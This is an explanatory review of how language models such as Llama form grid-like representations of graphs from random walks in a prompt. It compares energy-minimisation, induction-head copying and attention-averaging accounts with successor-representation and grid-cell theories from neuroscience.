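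*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tested newer models from two developers: Gemma-3 in three sizes and OLMo-2-13B. It used grids and straight lines of 16 and 25 words, with random pairs for the lines. Besides the energy, it measured the correlation between distances in the model and distances on the graph. Unlike the energy, this correlation includes words that aren't linked, so it shows whether words that are far apart on the graph are also far apart in the model.

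Both measures generally improved with longer prompts, but the details varied a lot. The table gives the length at which the correlation was highest in the model's final layers. The walk was either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply.

| Model | 16-word grid, in reply | 16-word grid, in message | 25-word grid, in reply | 25-word grid, in message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
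| Gemma-3-12B | 850 | 650 | 1,550 | 700 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 350 | 400 | 650 | 550 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 100 | 250 | 800 | 750 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the larger grid needed a longer prompt, which agrees with the direction of Park and colleagues' power law. The exception is Gemma-3-4B, whose best map of the 25-word grid came after only 100 tokens, when the walk had crossed each of the 40 links two or three times on average. The study describes this model's learning on that grid as less well-behaved, so the low number probably means that the map never became very good.

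In the strangest case, OLMo-2-13B, the structure for the line of 16 words formed quickly and then collapsed much later in the prompt. The model's map was best at a length of 150 when the pairs were in its reply, but at 1,400 when they were in the user's message. Neither the energy account nor the theory of low-frequency bias predicts that more text from the same graph should destroy the map. Researchers who measured this model at only one point in the prompt could conclude that it had learned the graph or that it had missed it, depending on the point they chose.

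Small errors in the prompt do less harm, at least to the predictions. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* gave each step of the walk a 1% chance of jumping to a random word. With a long enough prompt, Llama-3.1-8B stopped predicting invalid steps, even though they kept appearing in the text. This fits the theory's prediction that the model will smooth out such noise. But a program that counted which words usually follow each word, and always chose a common one, would also avoid invalid steps, so the result is weak evidence about the map.

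### Larger grids and hidden ones

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-27B on a 6×6 grid. They measured how sharply the path traced by the model's vectors bends from one word to the next. As the prompt grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model increasingly favoured neighbours over other words, and the path through its middle layers became straighter. This shows that the task works in a larger model and that the geometry changes along with the predictions. It doesn't show that the model forms a map, because the path can become straighter without the words forming a grid.

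The researchers also built a harder version, in which each of 16 places on a grid stood for four words with similar meanings, such as four animals. At each step of the walk, the prompt showed one of the four at random. They left out some combinations of words from neighbouring places, and the model still favoured these combinations when they came up later, so it had learned more than a list of the word pairs it had seen. But the words at each place already had similar meanings, so the model could have used categories from its training and learned only which category follows which. Four unrelated words at each place would have been a stricter test.

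### Do different words use the same directions?

Mark and colleagues looked for a code that people's brains reuse from one grid to another. One study offers a partial equivalent for language models.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3, a family of open models, at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They labeled the nodes of five graphs with the names of fruits: three rectangular grids, a triangular grid, and a grid whose opposite edges join up. The walks had 48 to 80 steps, far fewer than the about 1,000 that Llama needed for high accuracy.

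The researchers trained a linear probe instead of relying on principal components. The probe is a simple formula that converts each word's long vector into a few coordinates: two for most of the graphs and four for the one with joined edges. They adjusted the formula on 500 examples until linked words ended up close together. They then tested it on new examples and measured how often a linked pair came out closer than an unlinked one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the probe scored clearly higher on all five graphs.

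A single probe apparently works for many different placements of the fruit words. If so, the model tends to put its maps in the same few directions of its vector space, whichever word is at which place. This is weaker than a full code for grids, because the probe depends only on the distances between words and would work equally well on two maps that were rotated or mirrored versions of each other.

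The shared directions also depend on the rest of the prompt. When Matsutani and colleagues put solved examples before the walk, each using the same graph but with the fruits in different places, the map was about as good as before, but it had moved. A probe trained on prompts with these examples failed on prompts without them. The probe results resemble what Mark and colleagues found in the brain, but each type of graph had its own probe, so they don't show that grids of different sizes share a code.

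The results from short walks also make it less clear that the reorganization is sudden. A probe searches for the directions that best reveal the graph, whereas principal components show the directions that vary most. Information about the links may therefore be present after a few dozen steps but become the dominant pattern only much later. The models and graphs differ from Park and colleagues', so the results aren't directly comparable. A direct test would run such a probe on Llama at every prompt length to see whether the graph is readable before the bend in the accuracy curve.

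### How far up the scale the evidence goes

The main results come from small open models because researchers need access to a model's internal vectors, which companies don't provide for their commercial models. Gemma-3-27B is the largest model in which these studies measured a map of the graph. *Belief or Circuitry?* lists larger Llama models as a next step.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, but only on their written output. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at continuing a walk. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the two Gemini models often mentioned a grid of the right size. These answers could come from the reasoning the models write before replying, so they aren't evidence of a map in the models' internal vectors.

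*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* ran the task on small models, based on designs with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. It compared ordinary models with ones that reuse or duplicate their layers, but it recorded only the probability of valid next words, so its results don't show how small a model can be and still form the map. Llama-3.2-1B is the smallest model known to form it, and the evidence for much larger models is still only about their behaviour.

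## In what sense each geometry is spectral

Llama's grid and the entorhinal map both resemble the graph behind them. Calling either one spectral makes the stronger claim that its coordinates are low eigenvectors of a matrix built from that graph. Park and colleagues support this claim for Llama with a theorem and a direct measurement. For people, the idea comes mostly from a theory of rat navigation, and researchers have measured something other than eigenvector coordinates.

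### Patterns with little energy

The Dirichlet energy of a list x, with one number per node, is xᵀLx, which means multiplying the list by L, multiplying each result by the node's own number, and adding the products. Multiplying the earlier list (5, 2, 2) by L gives (3, −3, 0), so its energy is 5 × 3 − 2 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 9. This equals the squared difference between the numbers for "lamp" and "shoe", the only linked words whose numbers differ. Park and colleagues count each link once in each direction, which doubles the energy but doesn't change which lists have the lowest energy.

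A spectral embedding comes from minimizing this energy several times:

1. Among all lists whose squares add up to 1, find the one with the least energy. On a connected graph this is the constant list, with an energy of 0.
2. Among the lists at right angles to the first (the products of their entries, node by node, add up to zero), find the one with the least energy. Call it z₂.
3. Among the lists at right angles to both, find the next one, z₃.
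4. Place each node at the point given by its numbers in z₂ and z₃.

These lists are the eigenvectors of L, and each one's energy is its eigenvalue. On a ring or a square grid, z₂ and z₃ have the same eigenvalue, so rotating the pair does not change their energy, and the drawing has no preferred orientation.

Engineers call the same eigenvectors graph Fourier modes, because a signal on a graph can be broken down into them as a sound can be broken down into sine waves. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) also applies them to language models, but it uses a different graph, whose nodes are the tokens in a prompt and whose links are attention weights. The word "spectral" therefore means little unless the graph and the matrix are specified.

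### The theorem about principal components

Park and colleagues' theorem connects energy to PCA plots. It concerns a table H with one row per word and one column per dimension of the model's vectors. The singular values of H measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of several independent directions. The theorem requires some of these values to meet minimums that are positive and all different. Among the tables that meet them, the one with the least energy has z₂ as its first principal component, z₃ as its second, and so on.

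The proof goes like this:

1. Any table of vectors splits into patterns at right angles to one another, each with one number per word and a strength, which is its singular value.
2. The energy of the table is the sum, over these patterns, of the squared strength times the pattern's own energy.
3. Weaker patterns cost less, so every strength drops to its floor, and those without a floor drop to zero.
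4. The cheapest patterns available are the low eigenvectors of L, and the total is lowest when the strongest pattern has the least energy. With strengths of 3 and 2 and energies of 1 and 4, the right pairing costs 9 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 25 and the wrong one costs 9 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 40.
5. The constant list therefore comes first. PCA removes it by subtracting the average, and z₂ moves up to become the first component.

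Park and colleagues' non-degeneracy condition sets separate lower bounds on several singular values, which is a much stronger assumption than that the model doesn't give every word the same vector. If the vectors only had to differ by some total amount, all the difference could lie along z₂, and a rectangular grid would collapse into a line. A two-dimensional picture needs three lower bounds, one for the constant list and one for each coordinate. (The theorem as printed states that there are as many components as lower bounds, but the proof establishes one fewer.) The bounds must also differ from one another, because otherwise PCA could return any mixture of the eigenvectors.

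The theorem is correct in substance, but its result depends heavily on the floors, and it doesn't explain why a language model would have them. It also doesn't show that the model minimizes energy. Park and colleagues separately hypothesize that energy falls as the prompt grows, but energy can fall without reaching its minimum. In the weekday experiment, the two largest components still showed the ordinary week, which puts newly linked days far apart, so those vectors can't have been at the minimum that the theorem describes.

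### How well Llama's components match

Near the end of their paper, Park and colleagues compare the components directly with the eigenvectors using the cosine, which is 1 when two patterns differ only in scale and 0 when they are at right angles. They ignore its sign because a mirrored map is just as good.

| Graph | Layer | First component and z₂ | Second component and z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | last | 0.950 | 0.954 |
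| Ring | 10 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Honeycomb | last | 0.745 | 0.755 |

Unrelated patterns on graphs of these sizes would have an average cosine of roughly 0.15 to 0.27, so all six values are far above chance. The squared cosine is the share of each component that the predicted eigenvector accounts for, which is about 90% on the grid but only about 56% on the honeycomb.

Two choices may have raised the higher numbers. The researchers took the ring from layer 10 because it is visible there, and they fixed the rotation of z₂ and z₃ on the ring and the grid without saying how. Neither choice could produce a cosine of 0.95 from unrelated patterns.

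The bigger limitation is that the cosine barely distinguishes Laplacian eigenvectors from plain grid positions. If Llama had placed its 16 words at evenly spaced points on a square, their column and row numbers would have a cosine of 0.997 with z₂ and z₃. The measured values show that Llama's main components vary smoothly across the grid, but not that its coordinates are Laplacian eigenvectors.

### Two sums over future steps

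The formulas that neuroscientists use don't mention energy. The successor representation is

M = (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

Here T is the transition matrix, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The entry of Tⁿ for "lamp" and "fish" is the probability that a walk from "lamp" is at "fish" after n steps. Multiplying each of these probabilities by γⁿ and summing over n gives the expected number of visits to "fish", with later visits counting for less. With a γ of 0.9, a visit ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

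Communicability is the exponential of the adjacency matrix:

eᴬ = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The entries of Aⁿ count the n-step walks between two nodes. Garvert and colleagues preferred this measure because it has no discount to choose. They also tested a successor representation, but with A in place of T, so it adds up counts of walks instead of probabilities and favours nodes with many links. Its peak statistics in the brain data (4.8 and 4.7) were about the same as those for plain link distance.

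Both formulas use only powers of a single matrix, and taking powers doesn't change the eigenvectors. If T multiplies a pattern by μ, then T² multiplies it by μ², and the sum M multiplies it by 1/(1 − γμ). Similarly, if A multiplies a pattern by a, then eᴬ multiplies it by eᵃ.

On a regular graph, where every node has the same number of neighbours d, T = A/d and L = dI − A, so all three matrices have the same eigenvectors. A pattern with a high eigenvalue for A has a low one for L, so the smooth patterns with the least energy are also the ones that M and eᴬ weight most heavily. The mathematical comparison between people and language models rests mainly on this match, which is exact on regular graphs.

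### Where the matrices disagree

Most of the graphs in these experiments aren't regular. A corner of Llama's grid has two neighbours and a middle word has four, and the number of neighbours also varied on Garvert and colleagues' graph. On such graphs, T divides each row of A by a different number, and the eigenvectors separate. The three-word graph shows how:

| Matrix | First pattern | Second | Third |
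|---|---|---|---|
| L | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −2, 1) |
| T, and so M | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 1) |
| A, and so eᴬ | (1, 1.41, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1.41, 1) |

All three put the words in the right order, but their other patterns differ. For A, even the first pattern isn't constant, because "shoe" has more links than the other two words.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2014), in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, give the exact relation between T and the normalized Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2). Multiplying each node's entry in an eigenvector of T by the square root of that node's number of neighbours gives an eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian. Neither the normalized Laplacian nor the rescaled Laplacian in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* is the L in Park and colleagues' theorem.

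The differences are easier to see in a row of four words, where each rule spaces the words differently:

| Rule | Middle gap ÷ end gap | Cosine with z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Link distance | 1 | 0.997 |
| L | 1.41 | 1 |
| T (successor representation) | 2 | 0.997 |
| A (communicability) | 3.24 | 0.987 |

The gaps differ by a factor of more than three, while the cosines are nearly identical, so the gaps would be a better test. On the 4×4 grid, the eigenvectors of A would score 0.96 against those of L. Llama's 0.95 is lower than every candidate's score, so the small mismatch doesn't favor any of them. Llama's grid has wider gaps in the middle than at the edges, which is evidence against even spacing, but Park and colleagues don't report how much wider.

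### Five routes to one hexagon

On a regular graph, even the gaps don't help. For example, in a ring of six words, each linked to its two neighbors, the eigenvectors are waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls in one trip around the ring.

Frequency 0 is the constant pattern. Frequency 1 has two versions, a cosine with the values 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½ and a sine with the values 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87. If you plot the cosine horizontally and the sine vertically, the six words land on the corners of a regular hexagon. Frequency 2 repeats after three steps, so it would put opposite words at the same point. Frequency 3 alternates between 1 and −1.

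The cosine pattern is 1 at the first word and ½ at both its neighbours, so its eigenvalue for L is 2 × 1 − ½ − ½ = 1. For T, the eigenvalue is the average of the neighbours, ½, so with γ = 0.9 the successor representation has eigenvalue 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82. For A, the eigenvalue is the sum of the neighbours, 1, so communicability has eigenvalue e¹ = 2.72.

Neighbour mixing and multidimensional scaling also belong in the comparison. Neighbour mixing, which needs no prediction or minimization, starts with a long random vector for each word and adds the average of its two neighbours' original vectors. This multiplies the frequency-1 pattern by 1½. The similarity between two words is the dot product of their mixed vectors, so the pattern's eigenvalue in the table of similarities is 1½ squared, or 2.25. Multidimensional scaling starts with plain link distances, which on this ring are 1, 2 and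 3. It squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, and multiplies by −½ to get a table of similarities.

| Process | Frequency 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian (lowest comes first) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Successor representation, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Communicability | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Similarity after one round of neighbour mixing | 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
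| Scaling of link distances | 0 | 6 | −2 | 1.5 |

Setting aside the constant pattern, frequency 1 comes first in every row, so all five processes produce the same hexagon. The eigenvalue of −2 in the last row means that no arrangement of points, in any number of dimensions, has exactly these distances. The two-dimensional plot doesn't show this because the method discards negative eigenvalues and keeps the pair with eigenvalue 6.

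The agreement comes from symmetry. Any process that treats all six positions alike has these waves as its eigenvectors. The hexagon does exclude processes that push neighbours apart. If each word subtracted its neighbours' average instead of adding it, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.25, 2.25 and 4. Frequency 3 would dominate, and the six words would collapse towards two points. But from a hexagon we can infer only that neighbours ended up alike, which can happen in many ways. So if we find a ring in both a brain and a language model, we can't conclude that both compute a successor representation, or that both minimize energy.

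The smaller eigenvalues are more informative. Frequency 2 has 38% of the weight of frequency 1 in the successor representation, 14% in communicability and 11% after neighbour mixing. In the successor representation, this ratio is at least a third for any γ. Energy minimization doesn't predict a particular ratio, because the lower bounds in the theorem set the weights.

Even this test depends on an assumption about how the measurement relates to the code. The 38% applies if the similarity between two items is their entry in M. If each item's code is its whole row of M, the matrix of similarities between codes has the squares of these eigenvalues, and the figure drops to 14%, the same as for communicability. Researchers can settle this for Llama by computing similarities directly from its vectors, but with fMRI adaptation they have to guess how overlap between neurons turns into a weaker signal.

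### What researchers have measured in people

Garvert and colleagues and Tacikowski and colleagues compared distances measured in the brain with templates computed from the graph. None of the human experiments described so far measured an eigenvector. We would expect a good match with a successor template whether the brain stores M, its eigenvectors, or vectors that became similar in some other way.

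The matrices at least give different drawings of Tacikowski and colleagues' pyramid, because its corners have two links and its middle nodes have four. In an undistorted drawing, the inner triangle of middle nodes is half the size of the outer one. The table gives the inner triangle's relative size in drawings made from the lowest smooth eigenvectors of each matrix.

| Matrix | Size of inner triangle relative to outer |
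|---|---|
| L | 0.30 |
| T (successor representation) | 0.50 |
| A (communicability) | 0.62 |

In the drawing from the neurons, the middle nodes are pulled together, which looks like the effect of L. The researchers take their result to support the successor representation, but the eigenvectors of that representation leave the pyramid undistorted.

This isn't good evidence for L, however, because the same table of walks can pull the middle nodes in or push them out, depending on how one draws it. The researchers drew their map by multidimensional scaling, which turns a high number of walks directly into a short distance, so their successor template also pulls the middle nodes together when drawn that way. The eigenvectors treat the same number as an overlap between vectors. A middle node has many walks that lead back to itself, so its vector is longer and lands further from the centre.

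The closest thing to an eigenvector in people comes from the 2026 scanning study by Mark and colleagues. Its principal components are patterns across patches of the brain, not across pictures, but each component has a corresponding list of how strongly each picture evokes it. Comparing those lists with the eigenvectors of the hexagonal grid would be the human equivalent of Park and colleagues' cosines. Until someone does this, the spectral description remains a hypothesis for people, although it is based on a measurement in Llama.

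### Grid cells as eigenvectors

The hypothesis is stated most fully in work on rodents. A place cell in the hippocampus typically fires when the animal is in one part of a room. A grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires in many parts, which form a regular triangular lattice. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, propose that the place cells' activity at a given spot is a row of M, and that grid cells are the eigenvectors of M.

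To get predictions, they treated a room as a graph, with lattice points as nodes and links between adjacent points not separated by a wall. They assumed a random walk, computed the eigenvectors, and set negative values to zero because firing rates can't be negative. The low eigenvectors of an open room are broad waves, and some of the higher ones look like the lattice of a grid cell.

The theory's best support comes from what happens when the room changes shape:

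- In a square room, rats' grids line up with the walls, and in a round one their orientation varies much more. The eigenvectors do the same, because rotating a round room leaves its graph unchanged.
- In a trapezoid, the grid in one half of the room differs from the grid in the other half more than it does in a square. The eigenvectors also differ between the halves.
- In a hairpin maze, where a long corridor folds back and forth, the firing pattern breaks up and repeats in alternating arms. Many eigenvectors of the maze repeat in this way.
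- When rats first explore two connected rooms, their grid cells fire in the same pattern in both. Over several days, a single pattern emerges that covers both rooms. The simulated cells follow this course, but only because the researchers started them with separate eigenvectors for each room.

A code that measured only straight-line distance would not be expected to break up at the walls of a hairpin maze, so these results favour a code that depends on which places connect. They are weaker evidence for eigenvectors of M in particular. On a lattice, where most points have the same number of neighbours, the eigenvectors of L are almost the same as those of M. The smooth eigenvectors of A differ more, because their values shrink towards the walls, where points have fewer links. But they depend on the same walls and symmetries, so they would also turn freely in a round room and break up in a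 hairpin maze.

Stachenfeld and colleagues also suggest several uses for such a code. An animal that has seen only part of a room has a noisy estimate of M. Rebuilding M from its low eigenvectors removes much of the noise without the blurring across walls that ordinary sine waves would cause. The lowest non-constant eigenvector also tends to change sign at a doorway, so it can be used to find useful subgoals with little computation. The eigenvectors don't depend on γ, so the same cells could serve both short and long plans. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* also treats grid cells as building blocks for predictions about future value, but it calls their exact role in flexible planning unclear.

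Stachenfeld and colleagues raise one objection themselves. In a rectangular room, an eigenvector can have wide waves in one direction and narrow ones in the other, whereas real grid cells have about the same spacing in every direction. Other researchers had found that a related calculation gives evenly spaced, more hexagonal patterns if its components can't be negative and needn't be at right angles. Stachenfeld and colleagues conclude that the theory needs such extra constraints. The repair is reasonable, but components that aren't at right angles are no longer the eigenvectors of L or of M on a regular graph. The repaired theory keeps only the looser idea that grid cells compress a map of connections.

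The theory is also hard to refute by looking at single cells. Many eigenvectors don't look like grids, and Stachenfeld and colleagues match these to irregular cells in the entorhinal cortex. With so many eigenvectors to choose from, almost any firing pattern will resemble one. The model also predicts that place cells respond over a larger area near a reward, but in the experiment that Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated, the areas were about the same size everywhere.

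Grid cells stay coordinated when an animal changes rooms, which is harder for the theory to explain. As Mark and colleagues explain, two grid cells with the same spacing that fire in neighbouring spots in one room also do so in the next, even though the whole pattern may shift and rotate. Eigenvectors are defined separately for each graph, and the definition doesn't specify which eigenvector of the new room should go to which cell, so the theory needs an additional rule to keep the cells coordinated.

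### Indirect tests in people

Stachenfeld and colleagues discuss human data, but the data relate to M, not to its eigenvectors. In one scanning study, people saw abstract images in an order set by a random walk on a graph of tightly linked groups. Activity in the hippocampus was more similar for images in the same group. Rows of M are also more similar within a group, as are the vectors that neighbour mixing produces.

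One test does start from the eigenvectors. An abstract in World Wide's seminar listing for *successor representation* reports that people in a virtual reality experiment remembered positions less well in a trapezoidal room than in a square one. This is consistent with a model of grid cells based on the eigenvectors of M. But any theory in which a trapezoid makes the grid less regular predicts the same result, and rats' grids were already known to become less regular in trapezoids.

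Researchers who look for grid cells with fMRI use a more direct sign, though they still don't observe the cells themselves. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* explains that the entorhinal signal depends on the direction of movement, and that activity is more similar for directions a multiple of 60° apart than for others. But Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026) didn't find this effect in people who navigated passively (*Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*).

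Even a clear six-fold signal would not show that the brain represents the eigenvectors of a graph. An eigenvector assigns a number to each node, while this method combines movements through many places and keeps only their direction. The method also requires a space with directions. The 12 objects in Garvert and colleagues' study were linked in a graph that defines no angles between them, so a signal that repeats every 60° can't be measured there.

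## How attention puts the graph into a model's representations

Many processes can give linked words similar representations, so we can't infer what produced Llama's grid from its shape alone. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Park and colleagues suggest that the model searches for the arrangement with the least energy. Andy Arditi, in the ICLR Blogposts article, argues that the grid is a side effect of attention heads that copy words. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yongyi Yang, Hidenori Tanaka and Wei Hu attribute the grid to repeated averaging by attention across layers.

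### Energy minimisation and the case against copying

Earlier work had suggested that small networks trained on simple problems, such as fitting a line, carry out a kind of optimisation as they process a prompt. Park and colleagues propose that Llama does something similar to lower the graph's energy. Their formal hypothesis is the weaker claim that the energy at a given layer falls as the prompt grows. Optimisation would have this effect, but so would many other processes.

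They also asked whether the model might simply be copying. Their baseline, which they call the memorization solution, scores 1 if the current word has appeared before and 0 if it hasn't. For a graph of n words and a prompt of l words, its expected score is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

On the ring of 50 words, this curve reaches one half after 35 words and 95% after about 150. A stricter version requires two earlier appearances. Llama's accuracy rises slowly and then quickly, which fits neither curve, so Park and colleagues conclude that the model is probably doing something more interesting than copying.

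But the baseline only rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two sightings, and attention heads don't copy like that. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what a copying circuit computes in small transformers trained on random sequences. In the simplest case, the probability that word m comes next is

(K/V + N(m)) / (K + N)

N is the number of earlier occurrences of the current word, and N(m) is the number of those followed by the word m. V is the size of the vocabulary. K is a constant that acts like K extra observations spread evenly over the vocabulary, and it arises because the head gives part of its attention to a marker at the start of the text.

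On the grid, every word that has followed the current one is a valid neighbour, so the score is close to N/(N + K). The table uses K = 7 because that value gives the observed score of about 0.90 after 1,000 words of the 4×4 grid.

| Earlier appearances of the current word | Typical prompt length | Baseline | Copying circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 80 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 160 | 1 | 0.59 |
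| 30 | 480 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 60 | 960 | 1 | 0.90 |

On a logarithmic scale, the last column also starts slowly and then gets steeper, so that shape isn't evidence against copying. The column also implies a power law. The number of earlier appearances depends on the prompt length divided by the number of words, and doubling the side of a grid quadruples the number of words, so the bend should move to a prompt four times as long. I picked K to match one point, so a proper test would fit the whole curve to Llama's.

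*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses a slightly different baseline, which counts an earlier appearance only if another word followed it. The paper treats the resulting curve as a sign of when copying becomes possible, not as a limit on what a model can learn.

The ring is harder to predict by copying. Park and colleagues presented it as randomly chosen pairs of neighbours, so half of a word's earlier appearances come at the end of a pair, where the next word is random. Unless the circuit can tell where pairs begin, it would give valid neighbours only about 0.52 of the probability on the ring of 50 words. A much higher probability would show that Llama does more than copy whatever came next.

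### How an induction circuit follows a walk

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe heads that complete a simple pattern: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, predict B when A comes up again. The circuit needs two kinds of head in different layers. Here is how it would process the walk "lamp shoe fish shoe lamp shoe" on the three-word graph:

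| Position | Word | Word that the previous-token head copies in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none |
| 2 | shoe | lamp |
| 3 | fish | shoe |
| 4 | shoe | fish |
| 5 | lamp | shoe |
| 6 | shoe | lamp |

1. At every position, a previous-token head copies information about the preceding word into the current word's vector.
2. At position 6, the current word is "shoe". An induction head in a later layer looks for positions that carry a copy of "shoe" from the step before, and finds positions 3 and 5.
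3. It copies the words at those positions, "fish" and "lamp", into the prediction with equal weight.

The result is a probability of ½ for each, which is the row for "shoe" in the transition matrix. The circuit gets the right answer without a map of the graph because every step of the walk follows a link.

### What happens without these heads

To find the heads in Llama, Arditi gave the model a random sequence of 32 tokens twice. A head got a high induction score if it attended to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and a high previous-token score if it attended to the token just before the current one. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on both scores, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model read walks on the 4×4 grid.

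| Heads removed | Score after a long prompt |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads from outside both top-32 lists | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

A second replication supported the last result. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, measured 28% accuracy after removing the same kind of heads. Guessing among the grid words gives about 20%, so the model can do very little of the task without these heads.

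The score is lower without the induction heads but still climbs as the prompt gets longer, whereas it levels off without the previous-token heads. One plausible reason is that the remaining, weaker induction heads partly compensate for the missing ones, but they also need the information that previous-token heads supply.

However, the random heads are a fairly weak control. Previous-token heads are useful for almost any text, so removing 32 of them may damage the model in general. Arditi could have checked this by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary prose without them.

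General damage is a less likely explanation for the change in geometry. Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered the score to 0.40 but left the grid visible in the plot, whereas removing the top 32 previous-token heads broke up the grid. So a model can have the grid and still predict badly, and the grid depends on heads that copy the preceding word.

### A grid from random vectors

Why would copying the preceding word draw a grid? In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour. Each occurrence of "shoe" therefore picks up a little of "lamp" or a little of "fish", and the average over many occurrences contains "shoe" plus a blend of its neighbours. Arditi wrote this as

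new vector of word i = eᵢ + (sum of its neighbours' vectors)/(number of neighbours)

where eᵢ is the word's original vector. Arditi drew 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each and assigned them to the places on a 4×4 grid. PCA of the original vectors showed a shapeless cloud. After one round of the formula, it showed a clear grid.

It may seem surprising that one round is enough, because it makes only nearby words alike. Random vectors this long are almost at right angles to one another, so we can work out the similarities by hand. For a word in the corner, the new vectors have these cosines:

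| Other word | Cosine with the corner word |
|---|---|
| Direct neighbour | 0.59 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 0.18 |
| Two steps along the edge | 0.12 |
| Three or more steps away | 0 |

PCA turns these local similarities into a map of the whole grid. It finds the patterns that vary most across the words, and when each word's representation resembles its neighbors', those patterns change gradually from one side of the grid to the other.

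Neighbour mixing also lowers the energy without minimising anything. On the ring of six words, one round of mixing halves the energy relative to the overall spread of the vectors, from 2.4 to 1.2. The fall in energy that Park and colleagues measured is therefore no reason to prefer their explanation to Arditi's.

Arditi also looked at individual occurrences instead of averages. If the account is right, the vector for "math" should depend on the word just before it, and it did. The point for "math" usually lay between the average position of "math" and that of the preceding word, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

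Arditi tested only the grid, but the same reasoning applies to the ring. With random pairs, the preceding word is a neighbour about half the time and a random word otherwise. Over many occurrences, the random words add the same average vector to every word's representation, which PCA subtracts.

### Where one round of mixing falls short

Arditi points out that real heads don't add the preceding word's vector unchanged. A head in Llama first passes it through a matrix that can keep at most 128 independent directions out of 4,096, and the result may point in a completely different direction.

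This gap is more serious than it sounds. Suppose a head writes each copy into directions unrelated to the words' original vectors. Two words then become alike only if they share neighbours. On a grid, linked words never share a neighbour, for the same reason that one step up, down or sideways on a chessboard always changes the colour of the square. The map would come out wrong, as the ring of six shows:

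| Pattern on the ring of six | Weight if copies keep the word's direction | Weight if copies go in unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagon (frequency 1) | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Alternating (frequency 3) | 0 | 2 |

In the last column, the strongest pattern splits the words into two alternating groups. So the simple formula produces a graph only because its copies keep the original direction. Arditi's plot of individual occurrences suggests that Llama's copies partly keep it too, since the points lie between the two words' averages. Researchers could use the model's weights to measure directly how much of the original direction remains.

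Arditi also raises a problem with timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid appears clearly only after many words. Averaging over more occurrences can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues always averaged over only the latest 50 tokens, however long the prompt was. With one round of mixing alone, the grid should be about as clear after 200 words as after 1,400, so something else must change as the model reads.

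Ransome's direct reply to Arditi supports the mixing account in one respect. Ransome ran the experiment ten times with the same words in the same places and compared the planes of the first two principal components from each run. The planes were very similar, but they hardly matched when the same words were in new places.

Neighbour mixing predicts this because the left–right axis of the map is roughly the sum of the vectors of the words on the right minus the sum of those on the left, so moving the words changes the axis. Matsutani and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single probe could read the graph from Qwen3 across many placements of the fruit words. Both results could be true if the largest part of the map depends on the placement and a smaller part always uses the same directions. The results could also differ because they come from different models.

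Ransome doesn't accept that the grid is only a by-product, because removing the plane of the map also lowered the score. How the map forms late in the prompt is still unexplained, whatever it is for.

### Averaging over the whole text, layer after layer

Yang and colleagues offer an answer in which attention averages over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours, not just the word immediately before. They call the process double convergence, because the vectors settle down both as the text gets longer and from layer to layer. It has three steps:

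1. Within a layer, all the occurrences of a word approach a single vector that depends only on the word. At position k in the text, the remaining difference is at most a constant divided by √k.
2. Attention then replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of other words' vectors. In the attention that goes to neighbours, more frequent neighbours count for more.
3. The next layer does the same to the result, so the vectors also change step by step from layer to layer.

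For the proof, they assume that attention in every layer is a blend of four types. A word can attend to its own earlier occurrences, to those of its neighbours, to all the words, or to the first token of the text. The last two add nearly the same thing to every word, so they don't affect the map. In Llama, these four types account for more than 70% of the attention connections.

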